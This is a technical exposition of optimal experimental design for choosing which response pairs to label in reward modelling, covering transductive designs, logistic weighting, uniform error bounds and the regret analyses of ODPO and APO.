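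Soare, Lazaric and Munos (2014), in *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, moved from the average to the worst case. In a linear bandit, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and observes a noisy reward that is linear in the arm's features. To find the best arm, the learner needs accurate estimates of the differences between arms, but each measurement concerns a single arm. Their XY-allocation therefore chooses arms to minimise the largest variance of any estimated difference. They describe it as a transductive variant of G-optimal design and credit Yu and colleagues with the idea.

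They also state that the XY-allocation can be arbitrarily better than a G-optimal one. Their example has two arms with features (1, 0) and (1 − ε, 0), for which the worst factor is 1 for the arms themselves and ε² for their difference. But under both criteria, all measurements go to the first arm, so the improvement is a stronger guarantee from the same data. Preference labels already depend on differences, so this particular mismatch does not arise for response pairs.

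The general problem, with arbitrary query and target sets, got its name from Fiez, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits*, who also introduced the notation ρ. They give three examples of why the sets might differ:

- A bartender lets a customer taste affordable whiskies in order to recommend an expensive one. The queries are a subset of the items.
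- A drug laboratory tests doses that are too dangerous for patients, because the results help to predict the effect of safe ones. The items are a subset of the queries.
- A house buyer answers questions about single attributes, such as the distance to work, but has to choose between whole houses. The two sets have nothing in common.

Reward modelling has counterparts to all three. A developer may want accurate rewards for answers that only scarce specialists can judge, but have ordinary annotators compare easier ones. Bad responses that no user will see can be useful in comparisons because they differ strongly from good ones. Labellers could compare short answers that isolate one quality when the aim is to score long answers that combine many.

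### The condition that replaces Kiefer–Wolfowitz

Start with a single target pair y and a design whose labelled pairs span the space. Divert a small share ε of all the labels to a query pair z, so that the information matrix becomes (1 − ε)V + ε zzᵀ. At ε = 0, the variance factor of y changes at the rate

yᵀV⁻¹y − (yᵀV⁻¹z)².

The first term is the loss from taking labels away from the existing pairs, and the second is the gain from the new labels on z. The design is optimal for y if and only if the gain never exceeds the loss, that is, (yᵀV⁻¹z)² ≤ yᵀV⁻¹y for every z in Q. Bos and colleagues prove this condition for polynomials by taking the same derivative.

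With several targets, let r be the largest target factor under λ. A small shift of labels improves the design only if it lowers the factor of every target tied at r. Give these worst targets weights μ(y) that sum to one, and let M = Σ μ(y) yyᵀ. The average benefit of a label on z is then zᵀV⁻¹MV⁻¹z. The design λ is optimal if some choice of μ satisfies

zᵀV⁻¹MV⁻¹z ≤ r for every z in Q,

and in that case r = ρ(Y).

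The proof uses the fact that each variance factor is convex in the shares. Under any other design η, the factor of y is therefore at least as large as its linear approximation from λ:

yᵀV(η)⁻¹y ≥ 2yᵀV⁻¹y − Σ η(z)(yᵀV⁻¹z)².

We average both sides over the worst targets with weights μ. The first term on the right becomes 2r, and the second is at most r by the condition. The average factor under η is therefore at least r, so the largest factor is too.

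Conversely, suppose that λ is optimal and its labelled pairs span the space. Then no shift towards any η lowers yᵀV⁻¹y for all the worst targets y at once, so for every η at least one of them has Σ η(z)(yᵀV⁻¹z)² ≤ r. We can treat this as a game in which one player picks a query z, the other picks a worst target y, and the first receives (yᵀV⁻¹z)² from the second. If the second player knows the first player's mixture of queries, they can keep the expected payoff at or below r. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a single mixture of worst targets then keeps it at or below r against every query, and that mixture is μ.

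The condition is a case of the general theorem of Whittle and Kiefer mentioned earlier.

The average of zᵀV⁻¹MV⁻¹z over the labels is tr(V⁻¹M) = r, so at the optimum every labelled pair has exactly this value. The condition for minimising the average variance over targets with fixed weights μ has the same form. A worst-case design therefore also minimises the average variance when the weights are the least favourable ones. Yu and colleagues use an average of this kind, apart from their penalty.

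Setting Y = Q and μ = λ recovers the old theorem. Then M = V, and zᵀV⁻¹MV⁻¹z reduces to the ordinary variance factor zᵀV⁻¹z, which cannot exceed r because r is its maximum. The remaining condition is that μ gives weight only to worst targets, so every labelled pair must have factor r. The average factor over the labels is always d, so r = d.

Maximizing the determinant does not generally solve the transductive problem, because the gradient of log det V with respect to the share of labels given to z is zᵀV⁻¹z, which does not depend on the target set. A D-optimal design is therefore the same whether a developer cares about every pair or only two of them. It solves the transductive problem only when the targets happen to require the same allocation of labels.

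A narrow target can make it best to leave some direction without labels. The condition, with the pseudoinverse in place of V⁻¹, is then still sufficient for optimality but no longer necessary, so an optimal design can fail it.

### Three responses and two targets

Suppose one prompt has three responses with one-hot features, and only the comparisons of response 1 with response 2 and with response 3 matter. All three pairs can be labelled. By symmetry, the two target pairs should get equal shares a of the labels, which leaves b = 1 − 2a for the pair (2, 3).

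Only two numbers are unknown, the reward differences r₁ − r₂ and r₁ − r₃. In these coordinates the pair 1 v 2 is the vector (1, 0), the pair 1 v 3 is (0, 1), and the pair 2 v 3 is (−1, 1), because r₂ − r₃ is the second difference minus the first. The information matrix has a + b on the diagonal and −b elsewhere. Inverting it gives both targets the factor

(a + b) / (a(a + 2b)) = (1 − a) / (a(2 − 3a)).

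Setting the derivative to zero gives 3a² − 6a + 2 = 0, so a = 1 − 1/√3 ≈ 0.423 and b ≈ 0.155. The factor is 1 + √3/2 ≈ 1.866.

| Design | Shares (1 v 2, 1 v 3, 2 v 3) | Factor of each target | Factor of 2 v 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 2 | 2 |
| Targets only | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Transductive | 0.423, 0.423, 0.155 | 1.866 | 2.732 |

To verify the condition, we use V⁻¹, which at the optimum has 1.866 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. We weight the two targets equally, so M is half the identity matrix and zᵀV⁻¹MV⁻¹z is half the squared length of V⁻¹z.

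- For 1 v 2, V⁻¹z = (1.866, 0.5), and half its squared length is (3.482 + 0.25)/2 = 1.866.
- For 1 v 3, the entries are swapped and the result is the same.
- For 2 v 3, V⁻¹z = (−1.366, 1.366), and half its squared length is also 1.866.

No query exceeds 1.866, so no design does better. All three pairs attain the bound, as they must, since all of them receive labels.

The earlier reference design labels only the target pairs and does no better for them than the even split. The optimal design uses 15% of the labels on a comparison that is not a target, because it links the two targets. The gain is modest, with 280 labels giving the same variance for the targets as 300 under the even split. For the same number of labels, the variance for 2 v 3 is 37% higher than under the even split. The determinant falls to 0.93, from 1 for the even split in the earlier calculation, so a search for the D-optimal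 design would undo the improvement.

The same calculation works for K responses when the targets are the K − 1 pairs that contain response 1. With one share for those pairs and another for the rest, the minimum is

ρ(Y) = (K − 2 + √K)² / (2(K − 1)),

compared with K − 1 when every pair is a target. For 16 responses this is 10.8 instead of 15, a saving of 28%. The optimal design then gives 58% of the labels to pairs that do not contain response 1, although each of those pairs gets only a fifth as many labels as a target pair. As K grows, the saving approaches one half.

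### Finding the design

The largest target factor is a convex function of the shares, so general-purpose methods such as interior-point algorithms can minimise it for a pool of moderate size. For larger problems, Fiez and colleagues adapted the Frank–Wolfe search. At each step, it finds the query z and target y with the largest value of (yᵀV⁻¹z)² and adds weight to that query.

Degenne, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Gamification of Pure Exploration for Linear Bandits*, found that this rule fails to reach the optimal weights on a problem with only three arms. It also fails in the example above. At the optimum, a label on 1 v 2 has a benefit of 3.48 for its own target and 0.25 for the other, while a label on 2 v 3 has a benefit of 1.87 for each. The averages are equal, but the rule uses only the largest entry, so it keeps adding labels to the target pairs. The share of 2 v 3 shrinks towards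 zero, and the search converges to the targets-only design, which has a factor of 2.

Degenne and colleagues propose a version that also records which targets have been worst so far. It uses that record as M and chooses the query with the largest zᵀV⁻¹MV⁻¹z, the quantity in the optimality condition. This version reached the right weights on the instances they tried, but they left a proof of convergence to future work.

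We can judge an unfinished search without knowing the optimum. For any design and any weights μ on the targets, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

ρ(Y) ≥ (tr V⁻¹M)² / max zᵀV⁻¹MV⁻¹z,

with the maximum over Q. For the even split in the example, the trace is 2 and the maximum is 2.5, so ρ(Y) is at least 4/2.5 = 1.6. This guarantees that the even split needs at most 25% more labels than the optimum. The true excess is 7%.

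The shares again have to be converted to whole numbers of labels. Fiez and colleagues warn that drawing pairs at random from λ can produce a worst factor far from the intended one. Rounding procedures keep it within a factor of 1 + ε of the intended value once the number of labels is of order d/ε².

### How far the target reaches beyond the queries

A geometric bound shows what makes a target expensive. Consider all combinations Σ c(z)z of query vectors in which the absolute values of the coefficients add up to at most one. They form the convex hull of Q and −Q. Let γ be the largest number for which γy lies in this hull for every target y. If the targets lie well inside the hull, γ is greater than 1, and if some target lies outside it, γ is less than 1. Fiez and colleagues prove that

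ρ(Y) ≤ d/γ².

Under a G-optimal design, every query has a factor of at most d. The factor is a convex function of the vector, so its maximum over the hull occurs at a corner, and no point in the hull has a factor above d. The vector γy is in the hull and its factor is γ² times that of y, so the factor of y is at most d/γ².

For a single target, the dimension disappears and ρ({y}) = 1/γ². To see that this value is attainable, write γy = Σ c(z)z with coefficients whose absolute values add up to one, and give each pair the share |c(z)|. Estimate the target difference by adding up the average labels of these pairs with weights c(z)/γ. With n labels, the variance is

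Σ (c(z)/γ)² / (n|c(z)|) = 1/(γ²n),

and least squares does at least as well. Statisticians know this result as Elfving's theorem.

Bos and colleagues' work on polynomials explains why no design can do better. They show that the smallest variance factor at a point outside the measured set equals the square of the largest value a polynomial can take there while staying between −1 and 1 on the measured set. Similarly, two reward functions whose predictions differ by at most 1 on every query pair may still differ by up to 1/γ on the target, and they are hard to distinguish using labels on the queries. The more such functions can differ on the target, the more labels are needed to estimate it accurately.

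ρ(Y) is at least as large as the value of ρ for any single target in Y, so it always lies between 1/γ² and d/γ². In the three-response example, γ = 1 and ρ(Y) = 1.866, which lies between 1 and 2. Fiez and colleagues also give a lower bound equal to the squared length of the longest target divided by the length of the longest query. The denominator should be squared too, because the bound as printed can fail if a query vector is longer than 1.

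In the earlier accuracy and politeness example, the queries are (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the target (1, 0.1), the coefficients add up to 1.1, so the single-target formula gives a best factor of 1.1² = 1.21, with label shares of 10/11 and 1/11, close to the 90/10 split. Suppose instead that the available responses barely differ in politeness, so that the second query is (0, 0.1). The target (1, 1) then needs coefficients 1 and 10, which raises its factor from 4 to 11² = 121. Even with 10/11 of the labels going to the politeness query, reaching the same error takes about 30 times as many labels.

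If the available pairs do not differ in politeness, no number of labels will help. The target lies outside the span of Q, so γ is zero and ρ(Y) is infinite. Fiez and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the queries span the whole space. A developer has to check whether each target lies in the span. Targets from outside the pool of responses are the most likely to fail this check, and a later section covers them.

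### When a narrow target saves labels

The dimension of the target set matters more than the number of pairs in it. If the targets are available as queries and span only k dimensions, a G-optimal design on the targets alone gives ρ(Y) ≤ k. With 12 features, a million target pairs that differ only in the same three features have ρ(Y) of at most 3, compared with 12 for the full pool. A target set of just 12 pairs can also have ρ(Y) = 12, for instance if each pair differs in a single, distinct feature and no query has a larger feature difference.

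The saving is greatest for a single comparison. Soare and colleagues introduced a test problem that is now a benchmark. It has arms e₁ to e_d, each with one feature equal to 1 and the rest 0, and one extra arm at an angle of 0.01 radians from e₁. The best arm is e₁, and the extra arm is a close second. The two differ almost entirely in the second feature, so the design for comparing them puts over 99% of the measurements on e₂, even though e₂ is not a contender for best arm. In ten dimensions, spreading the measurements evenly over e₁ to e₁₀ makes the variance for this comparison about ten times as large.

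Restricting the targets to pairs that include the best response reduces the number of comparisons needed by much less. If the best response is labeled 1, the difference between any two other responses j and k is the difference between 1 and k minus the difference between 1 and j. Its standard error is at most the sum of theirs, so its variance is at most four times the larger of their variances. Fiez and colleagues use this step in a proof. It implies that, for the same worst-case variance, a design for all pairs needs at most four times as many comparisons as a design for the best response against the rest. With one-hot features, it needs less than twice as many.

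A developer also rarely knows in advance which response is best. Soare's benchmark is hard for a design fixed beforehand because any comparison could be the decisive one. Adaptive algorithms such as Fiez and colleagues' RAGE start with a broad target and narrow it as labels arrive.

### More pairs to choose from

Enlarging the query set can also lower ρ(Y). The minimum cannot rise, because every design on the old set remains available, and it falls if the new pairs extend the hull in a direction on which the targets depend. In the politeness example, adding the query (0, 1) to a pool whose only query along the second coordinate was (0, 0.1) lowers the factor for the target (1, 1) from 121 to 4.

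Comparisons across prompts are a large source of such pairs, because answers to different questions can differ in almost any respect, while answers to the same question are often similar. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, tested whether cross-prompt comparisons make labelling more efficient. They used prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with ten responses per prompt from each of three open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In every round they drew 500 prompts, which allow 22,500 comparisons within prompts and, by their count, about 25 million across prompts. The selection methods chose from a random sample of 20,000 cross-prompt pairs. The team then retrained a small neural network on the labels collected so far.

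Cross-prompt comparisons usually gave a better reward model for the same number of labels, and the improvement appeared for all eight selection methods. The candidate list had no more pairs than in the within-prompt runs, so the benefit came from the kind of pairs rather than from having more to choose from. The tests measured how well the reward model ranked 500 responses to the same new prompt, and how good its top choice was. The targets were therefore within-prompt pairs, even though the labels came from cross-prompt pairs.

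The largest improvement came with entropy sampling, which selects the pairs for which the current model's predicted preference probability is closest to one half. This is likely because two answers to the same prompt with nearly equal predicted rewards are often near-duplicates, so their difference vector is short and comparing them provides little information. Answers to different prompts can have equal rewards but very different features.

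D-optimal designs on the network's last-layer features were the most reliable methods in these experiments. Shen and colleagues prefer D-optimality partly because it doesn't require specifying which predictions matter. Their results therefore support a larger query set, but they did not test whether a transductive design would have used it better.

Cross-prompt labels also need an assumption that within-prompt labels do not. A reward term f(x) that depends only on the prompt no longer cancels. A comparison of an answer to x with an answer to x′ has the reward difference

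θᵀz + f(x) − f(x′).

If the features cannot represent f, the fit attributes part of it to other features. Suppose people prefer answers to pleasant questions, and these answers also tend to be polite. If the labelled pairs differ by 1 in politeness and the prompt term adds 0.5 to the reward difference, least squares overestimates the weight of politeness by 0.5. The reward model then overrates polite answers within every prompt, and more labels do not correct this, just as they do not correct for omitted features.

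Shen and colleagues acknowledge that cross-prompt comparison assumes people judge all prompts and responses on a single scale. They consider this plausible for prompts that differ only in wording, but note that the reward may change too abruptly between prompts for labels on one to help with another. Their experiments could not test the single-scale assumption, because the labels came from existing reward models, which by construction score every prompt and response on one scale. Human labellers may have no stable answer when asked whether a good recipe is better than a good legal explanation.

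The cautious alternative is to give each prompt its own unknown term and estimate it along with θ. This protects the weights but removes most of the advantage of cross-prompt comparisons. To predict a difference within one prompt, the unknown terms must cancel, so the cross-prompt comparisons must form closed loops from prompt to prompt. Each prompt in a loop contributes one response with a plus sign and one with a minus sign, so the responses can be regrouped into within-prompt comparisons that give the same total with no more labels. By Elfving's theorem, cross-prompt pairs then don't reduce the number of labels needed for a single within-prompt target. Large reductions therefore depend on the assumption that a few shared features capture how people's judgments vary from one prompt to another.

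## Yes/no labels and guarantees that hold for every pair

The variance factor yᵀV(λ)⁻¹y assumes that labellers report a reward difference with the same noise for every pair. In practice labellers only pick a winner, and a predictable pick carries little information. If one response wins 98 times in 100, the next label will almost certainly favour it too.

Let p = σ(θᵀz) be the probability that the first response wins. For one label ℓ, the log-likelihood has gradient (ℓ − p)z and second derivative −w(z)zzᵀ, where

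w(z) = p(1 − p).

The curvature of the log-likelihood for n labels that follow the design is therefore nH(λ,θ), with

H(λ,θ) = Σ λ(z) w(z) z zᵀ over all z in Q.

With enough labels, the error of the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ is approximately (nH)⁻¹ Σ (ℓᵢ − pᵢ)zᵢ. Each yes/no label has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the sum has covariance nH. As with least squares, this cancels one of the two factors of (nH)⁻¹ in the covariance of θ̂, leaving H⁻¹/n. The variance factor of a target y is then yᵀH(λ,θ)⁻¹y.

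| Reward gap | Win probability | Weight w | Labels needed, relative to a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 14 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | 101 |

The last column compares pairs with difference vectors of the same length. At a gap of 4, a thousand labels contain about 18 upsets, and the estimated gap depends almost entirely on that small count. The estimate is 4.25 with 14 upsets and 3.79 with 22.

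Scheid and colleagues' advice to compare responses that lie far apart in feature space therefore has a limit. Lengthening z increases the contribution zzᵀ with the square of the length, but it also widens the reward gap, and its weight eventually falls exponentially. Along any direction that affects the reward, a comparison gives the most information about the reward weights at a gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. Pairs are even more useful when the responses differ greatly but are nearly tied because each is better in its own way. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* criticises an earlier method for picking the second response at random, because the labeller would nearly always prefer the first.

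### D-optimality no longer minimises the largest variance

The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem still holds if √w(z)·z replaces z throughout. A design that maximises log det H therefore satisfies

w(z) · zᵀH⁻¹z ≤ d for every z in Q,

with equality for the labelled pairs. But the variance of a predicted reward difference depends on zᵀH⁻¹z without the weight. Minimising its maximum is a transductive problem even if the target set equals the query set, because the vectors √w(z)·z supply the information while the targets are the full vectors z.

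An example with two pairs shows the difference. Let z₁ = (1, 0) have a reward gap of 0 and z₂ = (0, 1) a gap of 4. Then H is diagonal with entries 0.25λ(z₁) and 0.0177λ(z₂). Its determinant is largest when each pair gets half the labels. The factors are then 1/(0.25 × 0.5) = 8 for the tied pair and 1/(0.0177 × 0.5) ≈ 113 for the lopsided one. Multiplying each factor by its pair's weight, 0.25 or 0.0177, gives 2, which is d. The larger factor is smallest when the two factors are equal, which requires giving the lopsided pair 93% of the labels and brings both factors to about 61.

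A developer could care about the predicted win probability instead of the reward. The slope of σ is w, so the variance of a predicted probability is w² times that of the reward difference. Minimising the larger of the two probability variances exactly reverses the shares, putting 93% of the labels on the tied pair.

| Design | Labels (tied, lopsided) | Variance factors | Standard error of win probability, 1,000 labels |
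|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | 50%, 50% | 8, 113 | 2.2, 0.6 points |
| Smallest worst reward variance | 7%, 93% | 61, 61 | 6.2, 0.4 points |
| Smallest worst probability variance | 93%, 7% | 4.3, 858 | 1.6, 1.6 points |

Few people would want the second design. Under the even split, a thousand labels already estimate the lopsided gap as 4 with a standard error of 0.34, which leaves no doubt about which response is better. Moving most of the labels to the lopsided pair cuts this standard error to 0.25 but raises that of the tied pair from 0.09 to 0.25. A real pool has many pairs that are close without being exactly tied, and the larger error would put many of them in the wrong order. Zhao and Jun object more generally that G- and D-optimal criteria depend on the width of a confidence interval but not its location. An interval from −0.2 to 0.3 is narrower than one from 3 to 5, but only the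 wider one shows which response is better.

The size of a large gap can still matter when the worse response is dangerous, because losing to it 2% of the time is very different from losing 0.2% of the time. Large gaps also matter when they are the only link between two responses. Suppose responses A and B are equally good and both beat a weak reference response by 4. Splitting the labels between A against the reference and B against the reference gives the difference between A and B a factor of about 226. Comparing A with B directly gives a factor of 4, so it needs only one label for every 57 used through the reference. *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits* (Jun, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gives the general form of this example. With two items of reward r and r − ε, separate yes/no ratings need on the order of eʳ/ε² labels to find the better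 one, while a direct comparison needs on the order of 1/ε² once a rough estimate exists. Developers who need to measure a direction with a large gap precisely should therefore look for a more evenly matched comparison that involves it before they put 93% of their labels on one whose result is nearly certain.

### The weights depend on the unknown reward

Since w(z) depends on the unknown θ, a common remedy, which Dope also uses, is to drop the weights and design for V(λ). Let κ be the largest value of 1/w(z) in the query set. Every weight is then at least 1/κ, so H is at least V/κ, and

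yᵀH⁻¹y ≤ κ · yᵀV⁻¹y.

An unweighted G-optimal design therefore keeps every factor at or below κd. Under any design, the largest factor in the pool is at least 4d, because the average of w(z)·zᵀH⁻¹z over the labels is always d and no weight exceeds 1/4. Dropping the weights thus increases the number of labels needed by at most a factor of κ/4. This factor is 2.4 for gaps up to 2, 14 for gaps up to 4, and 101 for gaps up to 6.

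The actual loss is often smaller. In the two-pair example, the unweighted design is the even split, and its worst factor of 113 is 1.9 times the optimum. With twelve orthogonal pairs, eleven tied and one with a gap of 4, the even split's worst factor is 679, about 6.7 times the optimum of 101. The loss is large in the second example because the bound concerns the single lopsided pair, whose exact gap may matter least.

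The alternative is to estimate the weights. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) does this and also chooses which labeller to ask. It notes that designs based on the unweighted matrix are not guaranteed to be optimal. Designs based on estimated weights are not guaranteed to be optimal either. In the experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues described earlier, a design based on a first estimate from 100 labels had a maximum error more than six times that of the unweighted design.

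### One ellipsoid or many intervals

Even when the variance is small for every target pair, some of the errors can still be large. With 24,000 targets and 95% confidence in each prediction, more than a thousand can fall outside their intervals. Two standard methods give a guarantee that covers all the targets at once.

The first is a union bound. For a normally distributed error, the probability of exceeding t standard errors is at most 2exp(−t²/2). If we allow each target a failure probability of δ/|Y|, the total is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every error is then at most

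√(2 log(2|Y|/δ) · r/n),

where r is the largest variance factor over the target set. If r is of order d, as for a pool with moderate gaps, the uniform reward error is of order √(d log|Y|/n).

The second way is to bound the error of the whole weight vector. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|yᵀ(θ̂ − θ)| ≤ √(yᵀH⁻¹y/n) · √(n(θ̂ − θ)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ)).

The first factor is the standard error of the target. The square of the second factor has approximately a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, so it averages d. Using a single confidence ellipsoid for θ to cover all directions therefore adds another factor of √d to the error, which makes the uniform reward error of order d/√n.

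Each multiplier below is the number of standard errors a method must allow for 95% confidence in all the predictions together, again using the normal approximation.

| Features d | Ellipsoid | Union bound, 24,000 pairs | Union bound, 1 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 11.2 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| 4,096 | 65.2 | 5.2 | 5.9 |

For Han and colleagues' pool with 12 features, the ellipsoid gives a slightly better guarantee than the union bound. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, the ellipsoid would need about 150 times as many labels as the union bound to give the same guarantee over 24,000 pairs. The ellipsoid also covers pairs not listed in advance, provided they lie in the span of the labelled pairs, whereas the union bound covers only a list fixed before the labels arrive. That list can be very long, because the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm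 of its length.

### The fixed-design bound for logistic labels

The calculations so far treat the estimate as normally distributed with covariance H⁻¹/n. This approximation can fail badly for yes/no labels. Suppose 100 labels go to the pair with a gap of 4. The formula gives a standard error of 0.75, but there is a 16% chance that the better response wins all 100 comparisons. The likelihood then keeps rising as the estimated gap grows, so the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite.

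Jun and colleagues prove a bound that holds for a finite number of labels. It applies to a fixed design, in which the choice of pairs does not depend on the answers. In the notation used here, let m be the number of distinct pairs labelled and define

γ = d + log(6(2 + m)/δ).

The number of labels must first satisfy a burn-in condition,

n ≥ γ · max zᵀH⁻¹z over the labelled pairs.

For any one target y of length at most 1, fixed in advance, the error is then at most

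3.5 · √(yᵀH⁻¹y/n) · √(log(2(2 + m)/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ, for δ up to 1/e. The width depends on the target's own variance factor. It contains neither κ nor the extra √d of the ellipsoid, and a union bound extends it to a whole target set. Earlier fixed-design bounds used κ times the unweighted standard error and needed a burn-in of order d²κ⁴, where Jun and colleagues' condition needs dκ at worst.

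The proof explains why a burn-in is necessary. The estimation error splits into a term that is linear in the label noise, which has the right variance, and a remainder that arises because the curvature changes between θ and θ̂. The remainder is proportional to the largest error D among the labelled pairs. Applying the same inequality to those pairs gives

D ≤ (noise term) + c·D,

and this bounds D only if c is less than 1. The burn-in condition ensures that it is.

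With δ = 0.05, the two-pair example has γ = 8.2, so the even split needs about 930 labels before the theorem applies. The 93% split needs about 500, because the condition involves the same worst factor that this split minimises. The design that looked so wasteful thus serves one purpose, which is to reach sooner the point at which the guarantee holds. After burn-in, the guaranteed interval is about four times as wide as the usual 95% interval for a single prediction. Zhao and Jun state the theorem with different constants, 2.4 in place of 3.5 and

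γ = 64(d log 6 + log((2 + m)/δ)).

This raises the burn-in for the even split to about 58,000 labels, so whether the theorem is useful for a real budget depends on the constants.

The weights in the burn-in condition are also unknown at the start, so Jun and colleagues begin with an unweighted G-optimal design and an assumed upper limit on κ. They tested the resulting algorithm on shoe comparisons with 25 features, simulating the answers from a logistic model fitted to people's comparisons. For two of the four attributes tested, "pointy" and "sporty", the search for the best shoe ended as soon as the burn-in did, after 238,000 and 229,000 labels. The smallest weights there were around 0.1, so extreme gaps did not cause the high label counts.

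Some dependence on κ will remain even with better theory. Jun and colleagues construct problems with yes/no labels on single items where the best item leads by a wide margin, yet any algorithm that finds it with probability above 15/16 needs a number of labels exponential in d. With numerical scores, a number proportional to d would be enough.

### From shares to whole labels

These bounds apply to whole numbers of labels, while a design consists of shares. A simple way to convert the shares is to give each pair z (n − s)λ(z) labels, rounded up, where s is the number of pairs with a positive share. Rounding adds less than one label to each of these s pairs, so the total does not exceed n. Each pair gets at least its share of n − s labels, so the information matrix is at least (n − s)H(λ,θ) for every θ. The rounding therefore does not require knowing the weights.

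The variances grow by a factor of at most n/(n − s). To keep this factor from exceeding 1 + ε, we need n ≥ s(1 + 1/ε). Some optimal design for V uses at most d(d+1)/2 pairs, so on the order of d²/ε labels is enough. Jun and colleagues use the same requirement. With ε = 0.1, this means 858 labels for 12 features and 92 million for 4,096 features. In the second case, the rounding procedures mentioned earlier are better because they need on the order of d/ε² labels.

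The numerical search can spread labels over many more pairs than necessary. Frank–Wolfe scales down the old shares at each step but doesn't set them to zero. If the search starts from equal shares on 24,000 pairs, all 24,000 still have a positive share at the end, and rounding up gives each at least one label. Starting from a small set of pairs that spans the space avoids this, as does removing the tiny shares and checking the worst factor again.

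### ODPO and its regret bounds

Scheid and colleagues turn the unweighted design into a complete procedure called ODPO, for Optimally Designed Policy Optimization. It goes as follows:

1. Embed every prompt with each of its responses and form the difference vectors of all pairs that share a prompt.
2. Run Frank–Wolfe until the worst unweighted factor is within a factor of 1 + ε of d.
3. Give each pair its share of the T labels, rounded up.
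4. Collect all the labels and fit θ by maximum likelihood with a small penalty on large weights.
5. If the estimate lies outside the unit ball, replace it with a vector inside the ball whose predicted choices are as close as possible to those of the estimate.
6. For every prompt, select the response with the highest predicted reward.

Step 2 starts from equal shares on all the pairs, so the procedure as written has the rounding problem just described.

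Scheid and colleagues measure regret by the prompt on which the selection loses the most true reward. For that prompt, let a* be the feature vector of the best response and â that of the selected one. The fitted reward ranks â at least as high as a*, so θ̂ᵀ(a* − â) is zero or negative, and subtracting it can only increase the loss:

θᵀ(a* − â) ≤ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ(a* − â).

The right-hand side is the error in one predicted reward difference from the pool. Regret is therefore at most the uniform reward error. Scheid and colleagues bound this error with an ellipsoid. The design keeps the standard error of every pair at order √(d/T), the ellipsoid contributes another √d, and the result is of order d/√T up to logarithms. In full, their bound on the expected regret is

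30(d + 2)/√T · √(log((4T + 1)/d^(1−1/d))) + 31/√T.

The 30 is the product of three factors. Scheid and colleagues assume that θ and all the response features have length at most 1, so no reward gap exceeds 2 and every weight is at least 0.1. Dropping the weights therefore multiplies the error bound by 10. The projection in step 5 doubles it, and stopping the search at ε = 1/2 multiplies it by 1.5.

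These constants make the bound useless for realistic budgets. With d = 100 and a million labels, the first term is 3.06 × 3.26, so the bound is about 10, but regret can never exceed 2 because no reward gap does. The bound drops below 2 only at about 33 million labels, and Scheid and colleagues say the usual number is between 1,000 and 100,000.

A union bound gives a much smaller error for the same design. If the pool has 24,000 pairs and every factor is at most κd = 1,000, the normal approximation gives a uniform reward error of 5.2 × √(1,000/10⁶), or about 0.17. Jun and colleagues' theorem, applied to the plain maximum likelihood estimate, gives 0.52 with the original constants after a burn-in of about 123,000 labels. With Zhao and Jun's constants, the burn-in is nearly 13 million labels, so the theorem doesn't cover a budget of one million. The design is therefore probably far better than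 the bound of 10 suggests, but how much of the improvement anyone can prove depends on constants that are still loose.

Scheid and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For d ≥ 16 and T ≥ d², any method has regret of at least

d·e⁻⁵/(4√T)

on some problem. In their construction, every coordinate of θ is either √(d/T) or −√(d/T). Flipping the sign of one coordinate changes the distribution of the T labels so little that, averaged over all the sign patterns, any method gets a given sign wrong with probability at least e⁻⁵/4. Each wrong sign costs at least 1/√T in reward, and there are d of them. With d = 100 and a million labels, the bound is 0.00017, about 60,000 times smaller than the upper bound.

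Both bounds scale as d/√T, and Scheid and colleagues conclude that ODPO is optimal up to constants and logarithms. This is true for the worst possible pool. The pool in the lower-bound proof contains a response for each of the 2ᵈ combinations of signs, so the logarithm of the pool size |Y| is proportional to d, and a union bound over the responses also gives d/√T. With the few dozen responses per prompt that are usual in practice, √(d log|Y|/T) is a smaller rate, and the lower bound does not rule it out.

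### Choosing pairs one at a time

APO, the method of *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, estimates the weights from the answers so far. In each round it refits θ, computes H from the current estimate, and selects the pair with the largest zᵀH⁻¹z for comparison. After T rounds it averages all its estimates of θ and selects the best response to each prompt under the average. Its regret, measured as for ODPO, is of order d√(κ/T), ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the length of θ. The regret of an earlier method had κ in place of √κ.

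The paper argues that the factor √κ is unavoidable in guarantees about rewards, as opposed to win probabilities. The two-pair example supports this, because even if the lopsided pair gets all n labels, the standard error of its reward difference is √(κ/n), while the standard error of its win probability is 1/√(κn).

The paper's counterexample to uniform sampling again depends on one prompt, whose difference vector points partly opposite to the vector that all the other prompts share. If the sample misses this prompt and the better response wins every comparison, the fitted reward ranks the prompt's two responses in the wrong order. With 100,000 prompts and 1,000 labels, this happens with probability at least 98%, and the regret is 11.5. The example requires reward gaps of that size, at which the better response almost never loses.

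In the two-pair example, asking about the pair with the largest zᵀH⁻¹z equalises the two factors, so APO would put 93% of its labels on the lopsided pair. The version used in the experiments replaces H with the unweighted V, which takes less computation to update, and would split the labels evenly. The regret bound is the same for both versions because its proof replaces H with V/κ, so the bound can't show which allocation is better.

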